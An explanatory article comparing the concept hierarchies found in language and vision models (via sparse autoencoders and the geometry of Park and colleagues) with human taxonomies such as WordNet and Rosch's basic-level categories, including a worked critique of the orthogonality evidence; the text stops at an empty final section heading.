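# Do the concept hierarchies inside AI models match human taxonomies?

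## What is being compared when a model's concepts are set against human ones?

A taxonomy is a set of concepts ordered by the relation "is a kind of". A corgi is a kind of dog, a dog is a kind of mammal, and a mammal is a kind of animal. Biologists and librarians build taxonomies on purpose. Every dictionary also contains an implicit one, because the definition of a noun usually opens with a more general term (a tree is a *plant* that is large, woody and so on).

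The neural networks behind today's language and image models mostly learn without being given a taxonomy. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network predicts text or recognises pictures well, and whatever concepts it relies on form along the way, without labels. Researchers can now extract some of these concepts, and some seem to fall under others, much as "dog" falls under "animal". Whether the resulting hierarchies match human ones is partly a question about learning in general, but it also matters in practice. People who examine a model's internals to find out what it is tracking will interpret them using human categories, and can go wrong wherever the model's categories differ.

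A model's concepts can be compared with several human taxonomies, which disagree with one another. Researchers also use "hierarchy" for at least four different properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

### WordNet and the ImageNet tree

Researchers usually compare a model's concepts with those in WordNet, an English lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Its units are meanings, which *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) represents as sets of synonyms, or synsets. For example, {board, plank} stands for one sense of "board" and {board, committee} for another. A synset identifies a concept for readers who already know English but doesn't explain it.

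Hypernym links connect the noun synsets, each link running from a specific meaning to a more general one. An x is a hyponym of y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation is transitive and runs one way only, so the links chain upward, for example from canary to finch, passerine, bird, vertebrate, and animal. Lexicographers entered the upward links by hand, and a program filled in the downward ones. Miller and colleagues describe the result as an inheritance system, in which a maple has all the features of a tree and its own entry only has to add what sets maples apart.

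Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, remarks that a synset usually has only one hypernym, but some have more. *Hierarchical Deep Learning Architecture For 10K Objects Classification* (2015) gives the example of a heifer, which WordNet classes as both a cow and a young mammal. WordNet is therefore a graph whose branches can rejoin, and a study that treats it as a tree has to prune it first. The 2015 engineering project required a strict tree, which it made by favouring the deepest branch for each synset. Some of WordNet's links also reflect the lexicographers' convenience. Miller and colleagues placed "cat" above both "big cat" and "house cat" to avoid making a term its own hyponym, although they grant that most people think first of the pet.

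ImageNet, the picture collection behind much of modern computer vision, takes its categories from WordNet. It holds 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets, according to *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018). Most research uses a smaller set of 1,000 classes from an annual recognition contest. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers picked these classes so that none is an ancestor of another, which makes them all leaves of the hierarchy. In an example from Olson, Hinck and colleagues' *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), "Pembroke corgi" is a class, while "corgi" and "dog" exist only as synsets above it. Each class belongs to one noun synset, so "crane" appears twice, once as a bird and once as a machine, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes.

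This tree is lopsided, which affects everything measured against it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, while the whole "person" branch consists of groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The organisers swapped in 90 breed classes in 2012 to test fine distinctions. Dog breeds therefore make up about an eighth of any score that averages over classes.

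The other peculiarity is that the general labels for ImageNet's 1,000 classes are inferred. The crowd workers who checked ImageNet's labels saw one proposed label at a time and confirmed whether the object was in the picture. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) shows the standard procedure for adding general labels: it takes 55 general synsets, such as plant, tool and vehicle, looks up which of them lie above each class, and applies those to every image in the class. Nobody judges whether each photograph shows a vehicle, so when a vision model's "vehicle" agrees with ImageNet's, it matches a lexicographer's link between words.

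### Basic level, prototypes and typicality

WordNet treats all its levels equally, but in ordinary speech people favour one level. Someone who sees a corgi usually says "dog", almost never "mammal", and "corgi" only if the breed matters. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called this middle level the basic level. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis et al., 1976), they looked for it in nine taxonomies of everyday things, each with three levels (for example, furniture, chair and kitchen chair).

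They had 200 students write down attributes of the things named. The students listed very few for "furniture", many more for "chair", and not significantly more for "kitchen chair" than for "chair". Other students described the movements they make when using each object, and the pattern was the same. People sit down on all chairs in much the same way, but hardly any movement is common to using furniture in general. Outline drawings also followed this pattern. Two cars overlap far more than a car and a motorcycle, and narrowing the comparison to two sports cars adds comparatively little overlap.

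The explanation Rosch and colleagues offer rests on a quantity they call cue validity. An attribute is a good cue to a category if things with the attribute mostly belong to the category, and a category's total cue validity is the sum over its attributes,

$$\text{cue validity}(y) = \sum_{x} P(y \mid x).$$

The sum is not a probability. If it were, the broadest category would always score highest. "Mammal" scores low because mammals have few attributes in common. "Corgi" scores low because nearly everything true of corgis is true of other dogs. "Dog" scores higher because dogs have a lot in common with each other and much less with neighbouring categories. Dogs were not among the nine taxonomies, but the same reasoning applies.

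The naming results are unusually clear. Ninety students wrote names under pictures, and some had packets in which "furniture" would have been enough to distinguish the chair from everything else. Of 1,618 names, 1,595 were basic-level and only one was more general. Another group judged the general names without error, so ignorance doesn't explain the preference. Word frequency doesn't explain it either, because the general word was more common in print in nine of fifteen comparisons. Small children show the same preference. When three-year-olds were given three pictures and asked which two go together, they were right 99% of the time if the pair matched at the basic level and 55% if it matched only at the level above. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

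Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* calls this the vertical dimension of categories. The horizontal dimension concerns members at the same level, some of which are better examples of their category than others. A robin, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. People agree strongly on these typicality ratings, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute, and the ratings predict a good deal of behaviour. People are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category. They call a penguin "technically" a bird, but never a robin. In a sentence about twenty birds twittering on a telephone wire, they can replace "birds" with "sparrows" but not with "turkeys". Typical members also share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with rival categories, so typicality follows from the same clustering of attributes that produces the basic level.

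A category's prototypes are its clearest cases, but Rosch warns against assuming that people store an ideal member, such as an ideal bird, in memory. She treats "the prototype" as shorthand for a pattern in people's judgements, which several theories of memory could explain.

WordNet represents none of this, since robin and penguin both connect to "bird" through the same kind of link. Miller and colleagues knew of this problem because it had already damaged the theory they were building on. In 1969 Collins and Quillian had found that people confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", which they confirm faster than "a canary has skin". This suggested that people search upward from canary to bird to animal. Then others found that people confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "an ostrich is a bird", although the two pairs are the same number of levels apart. Many psychologists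 concluded that memory for nouns is not an inheritance hierarchy. Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy and suggested that reaction times measure differences in how people use words rather than in what the words mean. That may be right, but it makes the hierarchy rather hard to test with reaction times. It also means that a model could match WordNet perfectly and still be quite unlike a person.

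### The choice of yardstick

Even the basic level can depend on how it is measured. Rosch and colleagues had predicted, from work by anthropologists, that the favoured level for trees, fish and birds would be that of oak, trout and sparrow. They found that it was one step higher, at "tree", "fish" and "bird", and attributed this to their students' limited knowledge of nature. Atran, Estin and colleagues measured which level best supports biological inference (if one oak has a property, do all of them?). They found that the level of oak and robin was privileged both among people raised in Michigan and among the Itzaj Maya of the Guatemalan rainforest. So Americans may name living things at one level and reason about them at another. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) raise the underlying question of how far the basic level is determined by structure in the world rather than by the perceiver.

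Whales are the standard example of a conflict between two human taxonomies. Dupré's *Are Whales Fish?* argues that English speakers once counted whales as fish, correctly by the standards of their own language, and that science never discovered otherwise, because "fish" is not a scientific category. A shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. "Whale" is not much better as a scientific category. Dolphins belong to the same order as whales and are more closely related to the toothed whales than the toothed whales are to the baleen whales, but they are excluded mainly because they are small. On Dupré's view, everyday and scientific classification are largely independent systems that serve different purposes. The philosopher Henry Taylor (2019) agrees that classification depends on interests but thinks both biology and everyday speech should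 drop "fish" altogether. The dispute also reached a nineteenth-century New York court, which had to decide whether a tax on fish oil covered whale oil.

WordNet mixes the two systems. Its criterion is what English speakers will accept, yet the chain above "canary" includes "passerine" and "vertebrate", which are biologists' words. The typicality ratings that psychologists collected don't match WordNet either. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised the classic ratings for use with language models, and in *From Tokens to Thoughts* they give the bat as an example of an atypical *bird*, although a biological taxonomy doesn't class bats as birds. The Itzaj Maya also put bats and birds in one group.

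Across cultures, folk and scientific taxonomies agree most closely at the lower levels. When Menominee, other American and lowland Maya participants sorted local animals and plants into piles, their groupings correlated with evolutionary taxonomy at about 0.75 on average for kinds like oak and robin, and at about 0.5 when higher levels were included. Models that matched scientific taxonomy closely on species and more loosely on broad classes would be doing roughly what people do.

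Individuals also differ. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked about 900 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Two people picked at random gave the same answer about half the time, which is no better than chance, but participants repeated their own earlier answers 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random. From the clusters of answers, Marti and colleagues estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Similarity is looser than category membership, and nobody doubts that a finch is a bird, but people also disagree about membership in borderline cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories*, found that people disagreed about whether bookends are furniture and often changed their minds between sessions.

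Comparing models with WordNet is still worthwhile, but the score measures agreement with only one taxonomy, which is partly scientific and partly lexicographic. A model that grouped whales with tuna would disagree with WordNet but might still match another good human taxonomy.

### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

On the model's side, the comparison starts with activations, which are the lists of numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes an input. An activation is often several thousand numbers long and can be treated as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per number. The numbers are not labelled, and a single one rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

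Most work in this area assumes that concepts correspond to *directions* in the space. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, set out, an activation $x$ breaks up as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction for one concept, each $f_i$ is zero or positive and gives the strength of that concept on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. The number of concepts is supposed to be far larger than the number of dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so concepts interfere with one another a little, and the scheme works only if few are present at once. It is a conjecture. It has been a productive one, and more complicated versions exist.

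If it holds, the job is to recover the directions and strengths from a large pile of activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to do this. The plain version that Olson and colleagues use has an encoder, which turns the activation into a list of strengths $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

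ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, active if its value is above zero and silent otherwise, and each latent has its own direction in the decoder. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the summed strengths. Without the penalty the SAE could spread every activation over all its latents. With it, each active latent costs something, and the number $\lambda$ sets the price.

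In a toy example, each activation is a pair of numbers, and the dictionary has three latents: "animal" with direction (1, 0), "doggish" with direction (0, 1), and "vehicle" with direction (−1, 0). The encoder measures how far an activation points along each direction and subtracts 0.1. A picture of a dog produces the activation (2, 1).

- The encoder computes 1.9 for "animal", 0.9 for "doggish" and −2.1 for "vehicle", which ReLU turns into 0. Two latents are active.
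- The decoder adds 1.9 × (1, 0) and 0.9 × (0, 1) and returns (1.9, 0.9).
- The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The strengths sum to 2.8, so with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.28 and the loss is 0.30.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. Olson and colleagues gave theirs 12,288 latents, eight for every number in the activation. And nobody hands the latents their names. A researcher looks at the inputs on which a latent is most active, sees a lot of dogs, and writes "dog", which is a guess about what the latent tracks. Bolik and colleagues make a distinction worth keeping here: a concept the model really operates on is one thing, and a latent the SAE has learned, which may or may not capture it, is another. (Much of the literature says "feature" for both.)

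### Four meanings of "hierarchy"

In one sense of hierarchy, the activation sense, a "dog" latent (the child) falls under an "animal" latent (the parent) if the parent is active whenever the child is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the share of inputs with an active child on which the parent is also active. Like WordNet, the paper's scheme lets a child have several parents.

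The vector sense depends only on directions, not on when anything is active. The vector for "dog" should equal the vector for "animal" plus a refinement that distinguishes dogs from other animals. In the toy case, the "dog" vector (2, 1) equals the "animal" vector (2, 0) plus the refinement (0, 1).

In the cluster sense, a hierarchy consists of coarse groups that contain finer ones. Researchers can look for one by measuring which of a model's activations for a few hundred nouns lie close together. If the activations for sparrows and robins form a tight cluster inside a looser one that also includes owls and ducks, and the looser cluster is far from the furniture, the space is hierarchical in this sense. This test doesn't require a dictionary of latents or a direction that means "bird".

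The answer sense is about whether the model's answers are consistent with "is a kind of" relations, which can be tested without looking inside the model. For example, a model that calls a corgi a dog, and a dog a mammal, should also call a corgi a mammal and attribute to corgis the properties it attributes to mammals. Of the four senses, this is the closest to WordNet's criterion, which was based on the sentences speakers accept.

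These don't have to occur together. If we replace "doggish" in the toy dictionary with a single latent for whole dogs, pointing along (2, 1), that latent reconstructs the dog perfectly by itself with an activation of about 2.24, and the loss falls from 0.30 to about 0.22. Training therefore favors a dictionary in which "animal" doesn't activate on dogs (researchers call this absorption). The activation sense then fails for dog and animal, but the vector sense still holds exactly, because the change is only in the SAE's description of the model's activations and not in the activations themselves.

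A latent can also count as a parent in the activation sense without representing a broader concept. One that was active on every input would count as a parent of everything, yet would mean nothing. Grandien and colleagues also require that the children of one parent resemble each other, which should rule out such a latent. They deliberately admit relations that no taxonomist would. For example, "tennis racket" counts as a child of "tennis", though a racket is not a kind of tennis. So a dictionary could do well by their standard and poorly against WordNet without either standard being at fault.

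Standard hierarchical clustering programs return nested groups for any set of points, even random ones, so a tree proves nothing until someone compares it with an independent one. Correct answers also prove little about how a model represents concepts internally. A language model has read many times that whales are mammals, and it can repeat this even if its activations for "whale" are close to those for "shark". Similarly, people readily agree that a penguin is a bird, but they take longer to say so than they do for a robin.

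## Is the WordNet hierarchy visible in the geometry of a language model?

Of the four senses of hierarchy, only the vector sense has a worked-out theory. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived how the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" should relate if a language model represents concepts as directions. They found the predicted relation in two open models, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet. Critics later found much the same pattern in lists of unrelated words, and even in random, untrained vectors. Only some of the original results hold up against this criticism, and working out which ones requires a little geometry.

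### Angles depend on a choice of coordinates

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Park and colleagues divide the model into two parts. The first, which is nearly the whole network, turns the text so far, $x$, into an activation $\lambda(x)$ at the final layer. The second is a list with one fixed vector $\gamma(y)$, the unembedding vector, for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up), and the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

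$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}.$$

Two vectors with a dot product of zero are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

The model's behaviour doesn't determine these angles. Suppose "dog" has the unembedding vector (1, 1) and "cat" has (1, −1), which are orthogonal. Doubling the first entry of every unembedding vector and halving the first entry of every activation leaves every score the same, so the model's predictions don't change. But "dog" is now (2, 1) and "cat" is (2, −1), and the cosine between them has risen from 0 to 0.6. Whether two concepts are orthogonal in a language model therefore depends on which of infinitely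 many equivalent coordinate systems is used.

Park and colleagues choose with the help of meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can change while the other stays put. The sex of a person and the language of the text are an example, since "king" can become "queen" or "roi" independently. A *causal inner product* is a way of measuring angles under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To estimate it, they whiten the unembedding vectors:

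$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\bigl(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma\bigr).$$

This subtracts the average unembedding vector $\bar\gamma$ and then rescales the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions. The activations get the inverse rescaling, so the predictions don't change. Ordinary dot products between the transformed vectors then serve as the causal inner product. Much of the later dispute is about this step.

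### Why a yes-or-no concept gets a length

Most earlier work on directions used concepts with natural opposites, such as male and female, where subtracting the vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gives a direction. "Animal" has no opposite word, so Park and colleagues start by specifying what effect its direction should have. Adding the direction to the activation, in any amount and after any text, should make animal words more probable without affecting any other concept, including the subdivisions of "animal". If adding it also favoured mammals over birds, the direction would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

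This is a stronger condition than it looks. Adding a vector $v$ to the activation changes the log-odds between two tokens by $v \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$, whatever the text. Choosing between "dog" and "parrot" is a subdivision of "animal", so the odds between them must not move, and this is possible only if both words have the same dot product with the animal direction. The same holds for any two animal words, and also for any two words outside the category, such as "car" and "flower". The entire vocabulary therefore falls on two values, with animal words on the higher one. A suitable choice of origin puts the lower value at zero. The remaining gap gives the direction a natural length, and the vector $\ell_w$ for a concept $w$ then satisfies

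$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} \lVert \ell_w \rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ falls under } w,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Dividing by $\lVert \ell_w \rVert^2$ turns this into a membership score of 1 or 0.

Like WordNet, the theory doesn't represent typicality, so a penguin gets the same score on "bird" as a robin. A word with two senses counts as a full member of both categories, so "crane" should score 1 on "bird" and 1 on "machine". The scores of real tokens scatter around these values, but the theory doesn't address how that scatter compares with people's judgements.

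### Categories as shapes, refinements as right angles

Once concept vectors have lengths, we can add and subtract them. The contrast between plants and animals is $\ell_{\text{animal}} - \ell_{\text{plant}}$. A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, becomes a polytope, the shape with the values' vectors as its corners. Three values make a triangle, and four usually make a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove that the polytope is a simplex if the model can set the probabilities of the values freely. In a simplex, no corner lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. They also note that their definition allows unnatural categories, such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

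They define hierarchy by sets of tokens, so that "mammal" falls under "animal" if every mammal token is also an animal token. Their central theorem, which they call hierarchical orthogonality, concerns the vector that leads from parent to child:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}.$$

Adding $\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$ to an activation shifts probability from other animals to mammals. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ must not change the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal, so the two vectors are orthogonal under the causal inner product. By the same reasoning, the contrast between plants and animals is orthogonal to the contrast between mammals and birds, and each step down a chain of concepts is orthogonal to the step before it.

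"Mammal" itself is not orthogonal to "animal". It equals the animal vector plus a refinement at right angles to it, as "dog" did in the previous section's toy case. Multiplying out the theorem gives another way to put it:

$$\ell_{\text{mammal}} \cdot \ell_{\text{animal}} = \lVert \ell_{\text{animal}} \rVert^2,$$

so the child's vector has a membership score of exactly 1 on its parent. And since "bird" also contains the animal vector, the cosine between "bird" and "mammal" should be well above zero.

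### The tests on Gemma and LLaMA

Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and its vectors have 2,048 entries. For each WordNet concept, Park and colleagues collected the tokens that fall under it. If a concept had only one child, they merged the two, and if it had several parents, they used only one. Around 600 of the concepts are nouns and the rest are verbs.

Their estimate of a concept's vector is a form of linear discriminant analysis:

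$$\ell_w = \bigl(\tilde g_w \cdot \mathbb{E}[g_w]\bigr)\,\tilde g_w, \qquad \tilde g_w = \frac{\text{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]}{\lVert \text{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w] \rVert}.$$

The formula averages the concept's word vectors, gives less weight to the directions in which those words differ most from one another, and sets the length of the resulting vector to the average word vector's projection onto its direction. The symbol † marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the matrix inverse because a concept has far fewer words than the space has dimensions. A plain average gives a similar vector, but the words scatter more around it.

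They first tested whether such vectors exist. They fitted each one to 70% of a concept's words and scored the other 30%. The held-out words scored close to 1, while random words scored close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that "mammal" received the vectors of arbitrary tokens, and the held-out scores dropped to about 0.

Next they checked whether adding the vector for a contrast changes that contrast without changing those lower in the hierarchy. The table gives the mean change in log-odds and its standard deviation across word pairs.

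| Vector added | Effect on the same contrast | Contrast one level down | Effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 in log-odds multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, so the intended effect is large. The side effects cancel on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often change more than threefold in either direction. The change in log-odds doesn't depend on the text, so these figures come from arithmetic on the unembedding vectors, not from text the model generated. Park and colleagues also fitted these vectors to the full word lists, including the words used in the test.

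They then compared the vectors of different concepts. Concepts close together in WordNet had similar vectors, whether they were parent and child or siblings such as "bird" and "mammal". After shuffling, the similarity between parents and children remained, but the similarity between siblings disappeared.

The last experiment tested the theorem itself. For each noun, it measured the cosine between the parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The cosine was close to 0 across the hierarchy, but far from 0 when a randomly chosen concept replaced the parent. The results were the same for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

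WordNet was awkward for the illustrations because its categories directly under "animal" include "chordate", "young" and "domestic animal", where most people would expect mammals, birds and fish. Park and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT-4 write lists of animal and plant words, which they checked by hand. The paper's pictures of animal categories show words from these lists plotted among the vectors of a different language model, and only the bulk tests use WordNet.

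### The same pattern in nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on data with no comparable hierarchy. One dataset sorts emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Another has five meaningless categories, the first containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked much like those for animals. Words for joy spread out around zero along the sadness axis, though the researchers thought they should be negative, and the nonsense categories formed polytopes. When the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, the animal categories still showed right angles and polytopes.

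Their explanation starts from the fact that nearly any two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. The cosine between two random vectors with $n$ entries averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for Gemma. Whitening adds to this effect by removing what the vectors have in common across the whole vocabulary.

As for polytopes, a handful of points in 2,048 dimensions will form a simplex unless something confines them to fewer dimensions, so the critics are clearly right that a picture of a simplex is no evidence of anything. But the theory also makes a stricter prediction, that each category's words cluster at their own corner. In the comments on the critics' shorter first post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a reader repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These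 also formed simplices, but their corners were nearer the centre than those of the animals, so the simplices may differ in size even if they have the same shape.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives an example of why the right angles need a closer look. The vocabulary has six tokens, the letters a to f, in a six-dimensional space. Whitening can then make their vectors exactly orthogonal, and we can give each a length of 1. We then invent a meaningless taxonomy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip".

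The vector for "lant" is simply $a$. The post writes the vector for "blegg" as the sum $a + b + c$, and with that choice the theorem's main relation fails:

$$\bigl(a - (a+b+c)\bigr)\cdot(a+b+c) = 1 - 3 = -2.$$

But the sum has the wrong length. By the rule derived above, every member's dot product with the concept's vector has to equal that vector's squared length. For the sum, these numbers are 1 and 3. For the mean, $(a+b+c)/3$, both are 1/3, so the mean is the vector that the theory prescribes. With it,

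$$\Bigl(a - \tfrac{a+b+c}{3}\Bigr)\cdot\tfrac{a+b+c}{3} = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0.$$

The step from "blegg" to "lant" is exactly orthogonal to "blegg". An invented hierarchy therefore satisfies the theorem, and the error in the post doesn't affect its point.

High dimension is only part of the reason, though. Two unrelated vectors would fail this relation, since it requires the child to have a substantial dot product with its parent. The relation holds here because $a$ is one of the three vectors in the average. Any child whose words are a subset of its parent's words will give the same result if the words are otherwise unrelated. Park and colleagues agree, and they derive this in an appendix for random vectors and any number of words.

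### What the controls can and cannot test

In the comments on the critics' first post, Kiho Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to a second version of the paper, which added the shuffled vectors and the random parents. A control can rule out the nonsense objection only if meaningless categories fail it. The table below compares the results for Gemma with the results of the same tests on unrelated vectors in arbitrary groups.

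| Test | WordNet concepts in Gemma-2B | Unrelated vectors, arbitrary groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of refinement and parent, all words used | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same, with a wrong parent | far from 0 | −0.5 for the letters |
| The same, with separate 70% samples for parent and child | near 0 | about −0.2 |
| Membership score of held-out words | near 1 | near 0 |
| Similarity of siblings | follows WordNet | near 0 |

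The figure for the wrong parent is easy to check. If "lant" has the parent "rube", whose vector is $r = (d+e+f)/3$, then $(a - r)\cdot r = 0 - \tfrac13$. The lengths of $a - r$ and $r$ are $\sqrt{4/3}$ and $\sqrt{1/3}$, whose product is 2/3, so the cosine is −0.5. Subtracting a vector unrelated to the child always leaves a difference that points partly away from that vector. The random-parent baseline therefore shows that not every pair of vectors in 2,048 dimensions would produce the right angle. It doesn't distinguish real categories from nonsense ones, because the letters a to f pass it too.

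In a more informative test, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the words used for a child were no longer a subset of those used for its parent. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones, roughly nine times the typical magnitude for two random vectors.

A rough calculation with plain averages accounts for the −0.2. Suppose a parent has $N$ words, all of them unrelated unit vectors. Averaging 70% of them gives a parent vector with a squared length of $1/(0.7N)$. Its expected dot product with the child's vector is only $1/N$, because some of the child's words are missing from the parent's sample. The parent vector's expected dot product with the child-minus-parent difference is therefore negative, and for a child with a third of its parent's words the cosine between them is about −0.19.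 This doesn't happen with Gemma's real vectors because animal words have so much in common that averages over different samples of them are nearly the same.

The held-out words show this more directly. Fitting "blegg" to a and b alone gives the vector $(a+b)/2$. The letters a and b each score 1 on it, but c scores 0, because a and b carry no information about c. Held-out mammals in Gemma score close to 1. So the nonsense objection does not refute the claim that WordNet's categories have their own vectors in the model, because those vectors, unlike vectors for arbitrary lists, predict where unseen members lie.

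Held-out scores for the critics' emotion and nonsense lists would have been useful, because plots of the words used to fit the axes are weak evidence for either side. One reader of the critique made this point about the original plot of "animal" and "mammal", where mammal words were bound to score high on both axes because they had helped define both.

Siblings are another good test because they share few if any words, so overlap can't explain any resemblance between them. In the letter example, the vectors for "lant" and "nant" are $a$ and $b$, and their cosine is 0 even though they have the same parent. Real siblings in Gemma do resemble each other, and the resemblance fades with distance in WordNet. This is probably the paper's best evidence that more than one level of the hierarchy is present.

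Even so, the right angle isn't evidence of hierarchy. Suppose that every animal word, including held-out ones, scores about 1 on "animal". An arbitrary child category made up of "tiger", "toad" and "turkey" would then also score about 1, if its vector behaves like an average of its words, as Park and colleagues assume in their appendix. By the identity given earlier, the step from "animal" to this category would be orthogonal to "animal". Using separate samples wouldn't change that, because the parent's vector hardly depends on the sample. The orthogonality thus follows from "animal" being a coherent category, and doesn't show whether the model groups tigers with other mammals or with other animals beginning with t. A better control would compare WordNet's children with random subsets of the same parent, and test whether held-out mammals lie further along the step from "animal" to "mammal"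 than held-out birds do.

The dispute about joy and sadness matters less. Park objected that the critics' plot used the vectors for sadness and for all emotions but never estimated one for joy. When the joy and sadness vectors are both estimated from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them is 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and their difference is 0.68. The correction is fair, because the plot's caption had presented sadness and the difference as orthogonal. But two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71 instead of 0.68, so the result shows little more than that joy is not a kind of sadness.

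The critics expected sadness and joy to point in opposite directions. They report that the original researchers replied by email that some texts make both "sad" and "joy" likely. That seems right for unembedding vectors, which have to reflect where a word can appear, since words for opposite feelings can appear in many of the same places. The critics still worry that if opposites look orthogonal, pushing a model away from sadness won't push it toward joy.

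### How much depends on whitening

Park and colleagues show in an appendix that the cosines in Gemma are no longer near 0 when the vectors are centred but not whitened. They take this as support for the causal inner product. A sceptic could reply that the right angle comes from the whitening and not from the model. The model's predictions are compatible with either set of coordinates, so we can't choose between them from its behaviour alone, and the case for whitening has to rest on how useful it is.

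The evidence is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE with two levels of latents, trained on a model's unembedding vectors. Without whitening, its latents had no coherent meaning. But *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares words' positions along 28 semantic scales with people's ratings of the same words, and finds that whitening reduces the agreement. The suggested reason is that human judgements on different scales are correlated, and whitening removes those correlations. If so, the coordinates that show WordNet's structure most clearly are not the ones in which the model best matches human ratings.

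Three of the four original authors have since moved away from flat geometry. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that two activations should count as close if they lead to similar predictions, which makes the geometry curved. Adding a concept's vector to an activation then has side effects. In MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches pictures with text, using plain addition to steer from "cat" to "dog" promoted pictures containing both animals along the way. The paper's alternative performs the addition in a different set of coordinates and disturbs other concepts less. The earlier theory defines its vectors by the effects of plain addition and assumes that vectors with no side effects exist. It may therefore describe an ideal that real models only approximate, which would fit the spread in the log-odds reported above.

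The method also covers less of WordNet than one might expect from the figure of 900 concepts. It works only with words that are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth, a baseball player whose name is not a single token. ImageNet's "Pembroke corgi" is excluded for the same reason. Golechha and colleagues add that it is unclear how to define concepts such as sycophancy or truthfulness in this framework, and these matter more to an overseer than animals do.

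Finally, the whitening estimate applies only to the last layer, just before the model chooses a word. Park and colleagues leave the earlier layers, where the model does most of its processing, as an open problem. Unembedding vectors may largely reflect which words appear in similar contexts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, find nearly the same approximate right angles in vectors computed from counts of neighbouring words, without a language model.

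## Where does that geometry come from, and does the model use it?

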